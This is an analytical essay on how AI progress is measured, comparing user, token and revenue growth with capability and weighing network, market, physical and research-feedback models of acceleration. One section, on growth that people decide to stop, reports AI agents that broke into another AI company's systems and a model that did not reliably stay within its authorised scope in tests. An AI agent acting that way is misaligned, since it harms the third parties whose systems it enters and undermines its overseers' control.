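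Some observers expect AI progress to accelerate. Cotra (2026), writing in a personal capacity in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, says a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project now expects an "intelligence explosion" in 2027. The same article quotes a sceptic who complains that METR's report is missing too much, and Cotra agrees that the debate urgently needs more concrete evidence.

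Progress compounds only if its rate keeps rising, so a single doubling of the rate doesn't show compounding. The arrival of reasoning models in 2024 also raised the rate, but Epoch's index then followed a new straight line. If Anthropic's 1.9-fold speed-up applied to the whole frontier, that index would gain about 27 points a year instead of 14. Companies usually release their unreleased models, or better ones, within months, so the difference should be obvious by the end of 2027. If public models are still gaining 14 points a year by then, the speed-up at Anthropic was temporary, specific to that company or specific to Anthropic's own index.

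## How AI adoption and AI use differ from AI capability

The number of people who use AI, how much they use it and the ability of the best models can change separately, and even in opposite directions. On 28 October 2026, Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon, which it called its strongest model, but at first released it only to a group of trusted cyber defenders. The same day, Google reported that its Gemini app had passed a billion monthly users (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*). Earlier that month, free users of the app had lost access to two of their three models.

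### People and firms

ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in 2023 (Willison, 2025, *OpenAI DevDay 2025 live blog*). It had 500 million at the end of March 2025 and 800 million that October (Digital Watch, *ChatGPT reaches 800 million weekly users as OpenAI’s value hits $500 billion*), just over 900 million in spring 2026 (OpenAI, *Accelerating the next phase of AI*), and 1.2 billion in September 2026. Growth averaged about 48 million users a month between March and October 2025, slowed over the winter, and then returned to around 50 million a month. The average from October 2025 to September 2026 was about 35 million a month, so without the spring figure, growth would look like an S-curve that has passed its inflection point.

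ChatGPT's weekly users can't keep growing at this pace indefinitely. About 6 billion people are online, and more than a billion of them are in China, where OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT. ChatGPT can therefore grow about fourfold at most. If it kept adding 50 million users a month, it would reach that limit in about six years.

Adoption figures also depend on what counts as using AI. In his speech *I/O 2026*, Google's chief executive said that AI Overviews, the summaries Google shows above its search results, have more than 2.5 billion monthly users (Pichai, 2026). Many of those people only wanted to search the web.

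The main source on AI adoption by American firms is the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey. The Bureau originally asked firms whether they used AI to produce goods or services, and the share saying yes rose from 3.7% in autumn 2023 to about 10% two years later. It then broadened the question to cover any business function, such as marketing or accounting, and the share rose from about 18% to about 22% in eight months. Multiplying the growth within each series (2.7 × 1.2) suggests that adoption has grown a little over threefold since 2023. Joining the two series would give sixfold growth, because it would count the effect of the broader question as adoption.

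The survey counts a corner shop the same as a bank with 100,000 employees. Adoption is nearly complete among the largest companies by some measures. Almost 90% of the Fortune 100 use Google's Gemini Enterprise (Pichai 2026, *Q2 2026 earnings call*). Neither figure shows how many of a firm's employees use AI, or how much of their work they use it for.

### Messages and tokens

Consumers sent ChatGPT 451 million messages a day in June 2024 and 2.627 billion a day a year later, according to *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025). Work-related messages grew 3.4-fold and other messages eightfold, so the work-related share fell from 47% to 27%. In July 2025, 700 million users sent 18 billion messages a week, or about 26 each.

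People also seem to use ChatGPT more the longer they have it. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start. The sample covers accounts opened from mid-October 2025 and activity through May 2026, so the six-month figure includes only people who joined in the first six or seven weeks. If the average leaves out people who have stopped using ChatGPT, it rises partly because light users quit. The figures also omit company accounts and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, so they probably understate business use, as OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) acknowledges.

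AI companies prefer to report tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write, each roughly three quarters of an English word. Google processed 9.7 trillion tokens a month in May 2024, about 480 trillion in May 2025 and more than 3,200 trillion in May 2026. In autumn 2025, when the monthly total was 1,300 trillion, The Decoder's *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month* pointed out that growth had slowed since June. The monthly growth rate then roughly doubled, from about 7% to about 14%.

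The same article argues that the total mostly reflects computing effort, not real use or practical value. Google's other figures support this. In May 2026, outside developers and companies were sending about 19 billion tokens a minute through Google's API, which connects their software to its models. That is about 850 trillion a month, or a quarter of the total. Much of the rest presumably comes from Google's own products. Google can raise its total by showing AI summaries on more searches, whether or not anyone reads them.

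### Why tokens grow faster than users

*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 100 trillion tokens that passed through OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to hundreds of models. From early 2024 to late 2025, the average prompt grew from about 1,500 tokens to over 6,000, and the average response grew from about 150 to 400. The same number of requests would therefore use nearly four times as many tokens. In a typical request, more than 90% of the tokens are in the prompt rather than the response.

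Responses grew longer mostly because of reasoning models, whose intermediate steps count as output even if the user never sees them. Reasoning models handled a negligible share of OpenRouter's tokens at the start of 2025 and more than half by the end of the year.

Automated agents have a larger effect because they usually reread their earlier work at every step. If an agent adds 1,000 tokens to its record at each step and rereads the whole record each time, a 20-step task takes 1,000 + 2,000 + ... + 20,000 = 210,000 tokens, and a 40-step task takes 820,000, nearly four times as many. Providers often charge less for text that a model has already read, but that text still adds to the token count.

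Falling prices also increase use, because people start giving AI tasks that weren't worth the cost before. If the price of a token halves and customers buy three times as many, they spend 50% more. The extra tasks are worth less on average than the ones they were already paying for, so token use grows faster than the value customers get from it.

Programming rose from about 11% of OpenRouter's tokens in early 2025 to more than 50% by late in the year, but it accounted for only 4.2% of the ChatGPT messages that Chatterji and colleagues classified. OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers, which explains part of the gap. Much of the rest could come from counting tokens in one case and messages in the other, because programming prompts on OpenRouter routinely exceed 20,000 tokens. If programming messages averaged 20,000 tokens and all others 1,000, 4.2% of messages would account for 47%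 of tokens.

### Splitting Gemini's growth into its parts

The Gemini app grew from 400 million monthly users in May 2025 to more than 900 million a year later, an increase of about 2.25-fold. Its daily requests grew more than sevenfold in the same period, so daily requests per monthly user roughly tripled (7 / 2.25 ≈ 3.1).

Google also reported in July 2026 that daily users had tripled in a year. That year ended two months later than the period covered by the other figures, so it allows only a rough split of the increase in requests per monthly user. If daily users tripled while monthly users grew 2.25-fold, the share of monthly users who open the app on a given day grew by a third, and requests per daily user grew about 2.3-fold (7 / 3).

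| Part | Growth in a year | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly users | 2.25-fold | 1.2 |
| Share of monthly users active on a given day | 1.33-fold | 0.4 |
| Requests per daily user | 2.33-fold | 1.2 |
| Daily requests | 7-fold | 2.8 |

Nearly 60% of the growth, measured in doublings, came from more use per monthly user. The number of users will probably level off first. It can grow only about fivefold before it includes everyone online outside China, and it is already slowing. The app gained about 50 million users between July and October 2026, compared with an average of 100 million a quarter over the previous three quarters. The share of users who open the app on a given day can't exceed 100%, and each person has time to type only so many requests a day. Requests from agents that run around the clock are limited only by what someone is willing to pay for.

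API use has not slowed in the same way.

| Reported for | Gemini app, monthly users | API tokens per minute |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | 650 million | 7 billion |
| Q4 2025 | over 750 million | over 10 billion |
| Q1 2026 | not stated | 16 billion |
| Q2 2026 | 950 million | 22 billion |
| Q3 2026 | over 1 billion | nearly 32 billion |

In the latest quarter, app users grew by 5% and API tokens by 40%. These figures can't be used to calculate tokens per user, because most app users are not the developers and companies that use the API. Between May and July 2026, the number of developers using Google's models each month rose from about 8.5 million to 9 million, and API tokens rose from 19 to 22 billion a minute. Tokens per developer therefore grew by about 9%. This is a rough estimate because the developer count also includes people who use Google's other developer products.

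### Revenue

Revenue combines several of these quantities:

revenue = paying users × use per paying user × price per unit of use.

Suppose an AI company has 10 million paying users, each using a million tokens a month at $5 per million, so it earns $50 million a month. A year later it has 15 million users, each using 4 million tokens a month at $2 per million, and it earns $120 million a month. The number of users grew 1.5-fold, total token use sixfold and revenue 2.4-fold, but none of these figures measures whether the models got better.

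Revenue can even fall while use grows. Pichai said in May 2026 that top companies process about a trillion tokens a day, and would save over $1 billion a year by moving 80% of that work from other leading models to Google's cheaper Gemini 3.5 Flash. The AI industry's revenue from these companies could then fall even if they processed as many tokens as before.

Subscriptions further weaken the connection between revenue and use, because a subscriber normally pays the same fee for ten messages as for a thousand. In spring 2026, OpenAI had just over 50 million subscribers, about one for every 18 weekly users. Business customers supplied more than 40% of its revenue. OpenAI could therefore gain hundreds of millions of free users with little effect on revenue. It could also raise revenue by selling more to a few thousand companies, which would add few users.

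Most of the published figures are unaudited, including counts of users and tokens, which companies define as they choose. AI start-ups usually report annualised revenue, which is revenue from a recent period, often a month, scaled up to a year. Anthropic said its annualised revenue rose from about $100 million in 2023 to about $30 billion in spring 2026, but it had not earned $30 billion in any year. Alphabet, Google's parent company, is publicly traded, so an auditor checks its annual accounts but not its quarterly ones in full. In *Q1 2026 earnings call*, Pichai (2026) said that revenue from products built on Google's generative AI models had grown by nearly 800% in a year. He didn't give the amount in dollars, so outsiders can't tell whether that was a large increase or a small one from a tiny base.

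Revenue also has a limit that capability doesn't. Anthropic's revenue grew about 300-fold in three years. If it kept growing at that rate, it would exceed today's world economic output, about $111 trillion, in a little over four years. Its growth will therefore have to slow a great deal, even if Anthropic's models keep improving as fast as ever.

### What use shows about capability

Slow uptake by firms is weak evidence that capability has stalled. Between autumn 2023 and autumn 2025, the share of firms answering yes to the Census Bureau's original question rose by only about six percentage points, while the best score on Epoch's index kept climbing. A firm may hold back because its data are confidential, nobody has decided who is liable for mistakes, or its staff would need training. A better model doesn't remove these obstacles. Slow uptake also doesn't show that capability is advancing,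 since firms would be slow to adopt a technology that had stopped improving too.

Rapid growth in AI use is weak evidence that AI capability is improving, because use would probably keep growing for years even if every developer stopped improving its models. Most adults don't use ChatGPT yet, new users tend to send more messages as they get used to it, and many firms have barely begun to connect existing models to their software.

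Use can also slow for reasons unrelated to capability. Google said in July 2026 that it was "supply constrained", meaning customers wanted more computing power than it could provide. In October it restricted free users to a smaller model, which could reduce the number of tokens they use even as the best models improve.

Use is better evidence of capability when it changes suddenly after a new model comes out. Aubakirova and colleagues found that use of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, jumped when developers released strong new ones, and that the gains lasted beyond the first weeks. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that the share of ChatGPT messages involving images and other media rose to 7.8% after OpenAI released a new image model in April 2026. People were probably using the new models for things the older ones did badly or couldn't do. An analyst still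 has to check whether the price changed too. Aubakirova and colleagues left xAI out of one comparison because it had given away one of its coding models for a while. A jump for one model may also mean that customers switched from another.

### Whether slow diffusion limits AI

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known argument that AI will spread slowly even if it improves quickly. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they distinguish inventing AI methods from developing useful products, and both from adoption and diffusion. New methods can appear within months, but diffusion takes decades because people, companies and institutions have to change how they work. Factory owners, for example, gained little from electric motors until they redesigned their factories around them, which took about 40 years. Regulation and the need for testing slow diffusion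 further in medicine and other areas where mistakes are dangerous.

Narayanan and Kapoor also distrust headline adoption figures. One survey found that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but most used it so little that it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5% of all working hours. Adoption figures don't measure intensity of use, so a billion weekly users is not proof that AI has transformed work.

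The Census figures give their view some support. If adoption by firms follows a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%, the rise from 18% to 22% in eight months implies that it will take about seven more years to reach 80%. Going from 10% to 90% would take almost 12 years. That is much faster than the median of 27.5 years that Greene and colleagues found across technologies and countries, but very slow compared with the months between new AI models. (The estimate uses only two rounded figures, so it could easily be wrong by several years.)

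The strongest reply is that AI can have large effects without spreading through the whole economy, because the companies that build it can adopt it first. They have the necessary skills, set their own rules, and do a lot of programming, which AI does comparatively well. Google's internal developer tools processed half a trillion tokens a day in March 2026 and more than three trillion a day by mid-May. Surveys of how many American firms use AI would not have shown this increase, because Google already used it. If such use speeds up AI research, capability could advance rapidly while the average firm is still deciding which AI tools to buy.

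Google's sixfold increase shows rapid adoption, but not how much more work Google got done. Longer tasks and prompts also raise the token count, and Naam's estimate that AI can reliably complete only about nine minutes' worth of human work inside Google suggests that people still have to check much of its output. Pichai says that one team working on the Chrome browser is on track to finish a two-year project in three months, but this is a forecast for a single project of reorganising existing code, which is unusually easy to automate.

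Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right about hospitals, courts and most ordinary firms, where the obstacles are mainly organisational. Their argument is weaker for AI companies, which have few of those obstacles. Measuring finished work inside those companies, for example by comparing how long similar projects take with and without AI, would help settle how much faster AI is making them, whereas growth in token counts can't.

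## Whether AI progress resembles a network, a liquid market or a physical process

AI's record is too short to show whether progress has a distant ceiling, so many forecasters compare AI to something better understood: a network, which becomes more valuable as it gains members; a liquid market, where trading attracts more trading; or a physical process, which runs only as fast as its inputs allow. Each comparison implies a different growth path and a different reason for growth to stop. Developing AI is also a kind of research, and economists have studied how research speeds up or slows down as knowledge accumulates.

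### Networks

Robert Metcalfe, who co-invented the Ethernet system for linking computers, has argued since about 1980 that a network's value grows with the square of its number of users. Each of n users can connect to n − 1 others, which makes n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs, so ten times as many users can form about a hundred times as many pairs. In *Metcalfe’s Law Recurses Down the Long Tail of Social Networks*, Metcalfe recalls using the idea to persuade early customers to try networks above a "critical mass", the size at which value overtakes cost if costs grow only in proportion to users.

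In *A refutation of Metcalfe's Law*, Odlyzko and Tilly (2005) argued that the value of a network with n members grows only like n log n, because some connections matter much more than others. Suppose a user's most valuable contact is worth 1, the next 1/2, the next 1/3, and so on. A user's contacts are then worth about 14 in a network of a million people and about 21 in a network of a billion, so growing a thousandfold raises the value per user by only about half. In another example from their work, reported in the Kurzweil Library's *Researchers* (2005), merging two networks of 1,048,576 members each raises their total value by 5% under n log n and by 100% under Metcalfe's law.

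*Tencent and Facebook Data Validate Metcalfe's Law* (Zhang, 2015) found that, of four laws, Metcalfe's (n²) best fitted data from Facebook and from Tencent, the Chinese company behind WeChat. *Facebook and Tencent Data Fit a Cube Law Better than Metcalfe's Law* (Zhang and Xu, 2023) repeated the test with data up to 2020 and found that n³ fitted better. Between 2013 and 2020, Facebook's monthly users grew 2.3-fold, from 1.23 to 2.80 billion, and its revenue 10.9-fold, from $7.87 billion to $85.97 billion. That growth in users would multiply revenue by 2.4 under n log n, 5.2 under n² and 11.8 under n³.

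But these tests use a company's revenue as the value of its network, and revenue per user can rise for reasons unrelated to network size, such as better advertising. Tencent's revenue rose by 19% in 2019 while its user numbers fell slightly, which no law based on membership alone can explain. Costs also grew roughly with the cube of the number of users, contrary to Metcalfe's assumption. The online essay *Metcalfe’s Law* agrees that the data support Metcalfe's law but calls it too dangerous to use as a guide to strategy, partly because of such hints that large networks become costly to run.

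Even if value grows with the square or cube of membership, it levels off when membership does. If membership n follows a logistic curve with ceiling K, n² follows an S-curve with ceiling K². It reaches half of that ceiling when membership reaches 71% of K. At the growth rate Zhang and Xu fitted to Facebook, that happens about two and a half years after membership passes its midpoint. Once membership levels off, value keeps growing only if the company gets more from each user. The membership ceiling is hard to know in advance here too. A fit published in 2015 put Facebook's ceiling at 1.45 billion users, and the 2023 fit put it at 3.03 billion.

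The number of users a developer has seems to have only a minor influence on the capability of its models, apart from the money those users bring in. If AI capability grew like a network, the developer with the most users would have the best models. But in June 2026 Anthropic had the best score on Epoch's index, though its chatbot has far fewer users than ChatGPT. More users do supply more questions, corrections and examples of failure, but a developer learns very little from the millionth request for help with a cover letter.

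AI agents that work together form a network in a more literal sense. A thousand agents have 499,500 possible pairs, but most pairs have no useful information to exchange, and every message takes tokens to read. If each agent reads everything the others write, total reading grows with the square of the number of agents, so Metcalfe's formula may describe a large team's token use better than its value. A team can also complete tasks that a single agent can't, which would raise a benchmark score without any improvement in the underlying model. Researchers could separate the effect of team size from improvements in the model by testing the same model in teams of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000.

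### Liquid markets

A market is liquid if people can buy and sell quickly without moving the price much. Dealers offer to buy at one price and to sell at a slightly higher one, and the gap pays them for the risk of holding an asset until the next customer arrives. If more customers come, dealers wait less and can accept a smaller gap. Trading then becomes cheaper, so more trades are worthwhile, which brings in still more customers.

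This feedback usually amplifies growth rather than sustaining it. Suppose 10% more trading lowers the cost of a trade by 4%, and each 1% fall in cost raises trading by 1%. If new investors add 10% to trading, lower costs add another 4%, then 1.6%, and so on, for a total increase of about 17%. Growth then stops until something else changes. If each round were larger than the one before, trading would keep growing by itself.

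As with currency swaps, turnover is limited by the cost of trading rather than the stock of assets. Suppose an investor trades f times a year at a cost of c per trade, and loses k/f a year because the portfolio is out of date between trades. The total cost is lowest when f = √(k/c), so each doubling of trading frequency requires the cost per trade to fall by three quarters. In this model turnover has no ceiling, but it grows exponentially only while the cost per trade falls exponentially.

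Liquidity can also vanish when prices swing wildly, because dealers widen the gap between their buying and selling prices or stop trading. This makes the market riskier for the dealers who remain. On 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by several per cent within minutes and mostly recovered within half an hour. Many automated traders had withdrawn, and some shares briefly sold for a cent. Trading volume was very high that day, so heavy trading doesn't guarantee liquidity.

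The closest parallel in AI is the price of tokens, since cheaper tokens increase use much as cheaper trading increases turnover. But an extra trader makes trading cheaper for everyone else almost at once, whereas an extra AI customer competes for the same chips. When computing power is short, as it was at Google in July 2026, extra demand leads to longer queues or higher prices until more hardware arrives. Over time, extra customers do help, by sharing the cost of training a model and justifying new data centres.

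Only part of this applies to AI capability. Revenue from customers pays for chips and researchers that make the next model better, so demand can raise capability months or years later. Outside investment, which still funds much of AI developers' spending, is more like liquidity, because it depends partly on each investor expecting others to keep investing and could disappear quickly. If funding collapsed, AI models would improve more slowly but existing ones wouldn't get worse, so capability would level off instead of crashing as liquidity would.

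### Chips, electricity, data and money

A physical process slows when an input runs short. The best-measured input to AI progress is training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model. Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* estimated that training compute was growing about fourfold a year. For comparison, mobile phone adoption grew twofold a year at its peak, solar installations 1.5-fold and genome sequencing 3.3-fold. The report examined four limits on this growth in compute: electricity, chip production, data, and the "latency wall", which exists because training steps must run in sequence and chips need time to exchange results.

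Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after a surge in 2023. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* cites an Epoch estimate that the total stock has doubled every seven months since 2022, or about 3.3-fold a year. Both can be true for a while because sales in 2023 and 2024 were large compared with the stock that existed before. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the stock's growth will slow towards that rate. A single training run can then grow faster only by taking a larger share of the world's chips.

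PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* reports an Epoch AI projection that, if trends continue, the leading AI supercomputer of June 2030 will need 2 million chips, cost $200 billion and draw 9 gigawatts (GW) of power. Its power demand would be nearly twice the 5 GW that Epoch AI estimated for all American AI data centres in 2025. The IEA's *Energy and AI* (2025) projected that the world's data centres would use about 945 TWh in 2030, up from about 415 TWh in 2024, growing 15% a year.

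These trends conflict with the IEA's projection. Epoch assumed that the US has half of the world's AI capacity, which puts the world total at about 10 GW in 2025. If computing power grows 2.5-fold a year and chips become 40% more efficient each year, AI alone will need roughly 180 GW in 2030. The IEA's projection works out to an average of 108 GW for all data centres. Either AI computing power will grow more slowly than it has since 2024, efficiency will improve faster, or the IEA's projection is too low.

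The stock of human-written text grows slowly, and AI developers already train on much of it. *Slowdown After 2028*, an essay on the limits of AI training, projects that natural text will run out around the end of this decade. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) consider data a possible bottleneck but suggest that the supply of practice tasks for later stages of training may be more elastic, since AI systems could help create them. There are almost no public figures on developers' data spending, so outsiders can't tell how close this limit is.

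Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, up 77% from $410 billion in 2025 (Tom's Hardware, 2026), though not all of it is for AI. At that growth rate, the total would pass a tenth of today's world economic output in about five years. *Slowdown After 2028* argues that training compute will therefore grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029, so an increase like the one in the roughly six years after ChatGPT's release would take 20 to 25 years.

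Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* concludes that growth in all these inputs can continue until 2030. The most credible reasons it gives for a departure from the trend are changes in investor sentiment, tight regulation, shortages of chips or energy, and the automation of AI research. The two forecasts conflict less than they seem to, because one is about whether the trend can continue until 2030 and the other is about whether it slows soon afterwards.

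### What scaling laws say about the shape

Scaling laws describe how a model's performance improves with the resources used to train it. The best-known one, which Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022, has the form

prediction error = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the size of the model, D the amount of training text, and E an error that no amount of training removes. In the original fit, halving the last term takes about twelve times as much text. Prediction error therefore approaches a floor, with smaller and smaller gains for the same amount of extra data.

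Capability needn't approach a ceiling in the same way, because a small reduction in error can make the difference between a proof that works and one that fails. Cunningham and colleagues use Epoch's data to relate its capability index to compute:

index = constant + 6.5 × ln(training compute × algorithmic efficiency)

Algorithmic efficiency measures how little compute a developer needs to reach a given capability, so tripling it cuts the compute needed to a third. Under this formula, each tenfold increase in the product of compute and efficiency adds 15 points. If efficiency stays constant, going from 1 unit of compute to 10 takes 9 extra units, the next 15 points take 90, and the 15 after that take 900. Steady gains therefore require exponentially growing inputs. If compute instead rose by the same amount each year, capability would grow logarithmically, with no ceiling.

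This table uses the formula to show the effect of slower growth in compute. The third row shows roughly what would happen if spending stopped growing and only computing per dollar improved.

| Growth in training compute per year | Growth in algorithmic efficiency per year | Index points per year |
|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 3-fold | 16 |
| 2.5-fold | 3-fold | 13 |
| 1.3-fold | 3-fold | 9 |
| none | 3-fold | 7 |
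| none | 1.5-fold | 3 |

The index has gained about 14 points a year since late 2024, which is within the range of the top two rows. This agreement is reassuring but not independent confirmation, because researchers usually estimate algorithmic progress as the improvement that compute doesn't explain.

A slowdown in compute could also slow algorithmic progress, as in the last row. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that efficiency has improved by about 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold for the largest ones, so some new methods may help only at large scale. In the extreme case they describe, capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. With T fixed at 100, increasing A from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but increasing A further has no effect.

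### Research that speeds up research

Chips, power and money come from outside the research process, but ideas build on earlier ideas. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones and colleagues found that keeping up Moore's law took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Chip density kept growing at about the same percentage rate only because the industry kept adding researchers. They found a similar pattern in farming, medicine and the economy as a whole. If AI research works the same way, progress will slow once developers stop increasing their research effort.

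AI could change this by doing some of the research itself. Cunningham and colleagues ask when such help would produce a "self-sustaining acceleration", in which progress keeps speeding up even if the number of researchers and the amount of compute stay fixed. The condition is

return to research × gain in research effort per index point × 6.5 > 1.

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that efficiency and effort have each roughly tripled every year, so they set the ratio at 1. Each additional index point must therefore raise research productivity by about 15%.

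For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. In 2026, Anthropic's engineers estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, well below the threshold, which would have required roughly a tenfold gain. Cunningham and colleagues consider even the fourfold figure very likely an overestimate. Total research output also rises by less than engineers' productivity, because research also needs compute for experiments.

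The comparison is fragile because the 9% is an average over 16 points, and the gain per point has probably risen. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, it would be 19% per point, above the threshold. The return to research is also uncertain. One estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite puts the growth of algorithmic efficiency at tenfold a year instead of threefold, which would lower the threshold to about 7%. But tenfold growth in efficiency and fourfold growth in compute should have added 24 index points a year, far more than Epoch recorded, so the threefold estimate fits the formula better.

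Another calculation in the paper supports the opposite conclusion. It sets the gain in research effort per point equal to the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers, multiplied by a factor of 0.15 to 0.3. The factor reflects how well a smarter model substitutes for more copies of a weaker one. For the gain to reach 15%, a developer would have to spend half of its research budget on running AI researchers if the factor is 0.3, and all of it if the factor is 0.15. However, the factor comes from 2023 studies, and nobody outside the companies knows the current share.

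That share has been rising. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the part of its research compute devoted to internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Willison (2026) reproduces an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rises from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in spring 2026 as in 2024. All three figures measure activity, not how many useful ideas it produced.

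The evidence that AI agents can find new ideas is weaker. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, 82 successive improvements made training 33 times faster. According to The Decoder, METR estimated that each 1% gain had taken about 16 hours of human work, or around 5,600 hours in total. METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on the record of March 2026, and reported that AI agents had made only small contributions so far. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such agents to robots that can quickly pick the low-hanging fruit, after which progress depends on whether better robots can reach higher branches.

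AI could also speed up only part of the work, producing what Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. Suppose training has two stages that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one. Making that stage ten times as efficient cuts the total compute from 100 units to 55. Making it a million times as efficient still leaves about 50, so overall efficiency at most doubles. Progress would accelerate and then level off in an S-curve, even if AI kept making that stage more efficient.

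Feedback below the threshold can still make progress much faster. At 9% per point, the three terms multiply to about 0.56, so each improvement leads to about 0.56 of a further one. The sum 1 + 0.56 + 0.31 + ... is about 2.3. If the terms stayed constant, and researchers and compute kept growing, progress would eventually run at more than twice the rate it would have without AI's help. So the 1.9-fold acceleration METR estimated at Anthropic is compatible with feedback too weak to sustain itself. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the same threshold with a reproduction number, as in epidemiology, and points out that AI research could also pass the threshold before any acceleration is visible.

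In a METR (2026) note, two of the paper's co-authors call the calibration very loose. They see several reasons why an acceleration might fizzle out but find the evidence for none of them overwhelming, and they can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. The data are too weak to justify confidence either that such an acceleration will fizzle out or that one has begun.

### Growth that people decide to stop

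None of these comparisons allows for a developer that could continue but chooses not to. After its agents broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios. It kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold until 28 August. Anthropic said the same month that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September OpenAI paused training of its latest models again, the Associated Press reported. Reuters reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in tests.

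Epoch's index usually rises about half a point in two weeks, so a pause of that length would be far too short to see in the data. A year-long pause would forgo 14 points and look exactly like a plateau. If developers withhold models, the public record can also flatten while the best unreleased models keep improving. An analyst who fits a curve to released models should therefore check whether developers had reached a limit or had stopped on purpose.

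Other people can stop growth too. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in The Economist that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and that projects worth $85 billion had been cancelled in three years. That total is small compared with the $725 billion that four companies planned to invest in 2026 alone, but opposition could grow as projects become larger and more numerous.

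### Which comparison fits which measure

| Comparison | How growth works | What ends it | Where it fits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | value grows faster than membership | new members run out | services whose users connect with each other |
| Liquid market | lower costs bring more use, which lowers costs | costs stop falling, or participants leave | tokens and other measures of AI use |
| Physical process | capability grows with the logarithm of inputs | inputs stop growing exponentially | Epoch's index so far |
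| Research | each advance makes the next easier or harder | ideas get harder faster than tools improve | algorithmic efficiency |

For capability, the comparison to a physical process currently has the best support, because steady gains on Epoch's index are reasonably consistent with exponential growth in compute. It predicts that progress will slow if growth in compute slows, and roughly by how much, but it doesn't predict a fixed ceiling. The comparison to research would matter most after such a slowdown, because maintaining the pace of progress would then require better algorithms.

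A slowdown in compute growth would therefore be the most informative test. If growth in training compute fell to 1.3-fold a year and the index still gained 14 points a year, algorithmic efficiency would have to be growing more than sixfold a year, about twice its historical rate. That would be strong evidence that AI's help with research was replacing hardware. If the index slowed to 9 points a year or fewer, hardware would have accounted for most of the earlier gains. A fall in compute growth from fourfold to 2.5-fold a year would be a much weaker test, because it should slow the index by only about 3 points a year. That is no more than the uncertainty in a single leading model's score, so the change would take two years or more to detect.

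Testing the network comparison requires comparing developers that have similar amounts of compute but very different numbers of users. If their models improve at the same rate, users contribute little to progress beyond revenue. The market comparison would be supported if a fall in token prices led to more revenue, then to more data centres, and only later to better models. If capability rose before revenue, customers would be responding to progress rather than causing it.

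Developers already have much of the information these tests need. Outsiders have little reliable data on the training compute of models released since 2024, so they can't tell whether its growth has already slowed. Cunningham and colleagues propose that companies publish this data, along with how they divide research spending among people, experiments and AI agents. They also suggest an experiment in which a company gives research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute. If teams with more labour but no more compute made little extra progress, adding many automated researchers would be unlikely to help much either. Because the experiment would be expensive, they suggest a cheaper survey asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.
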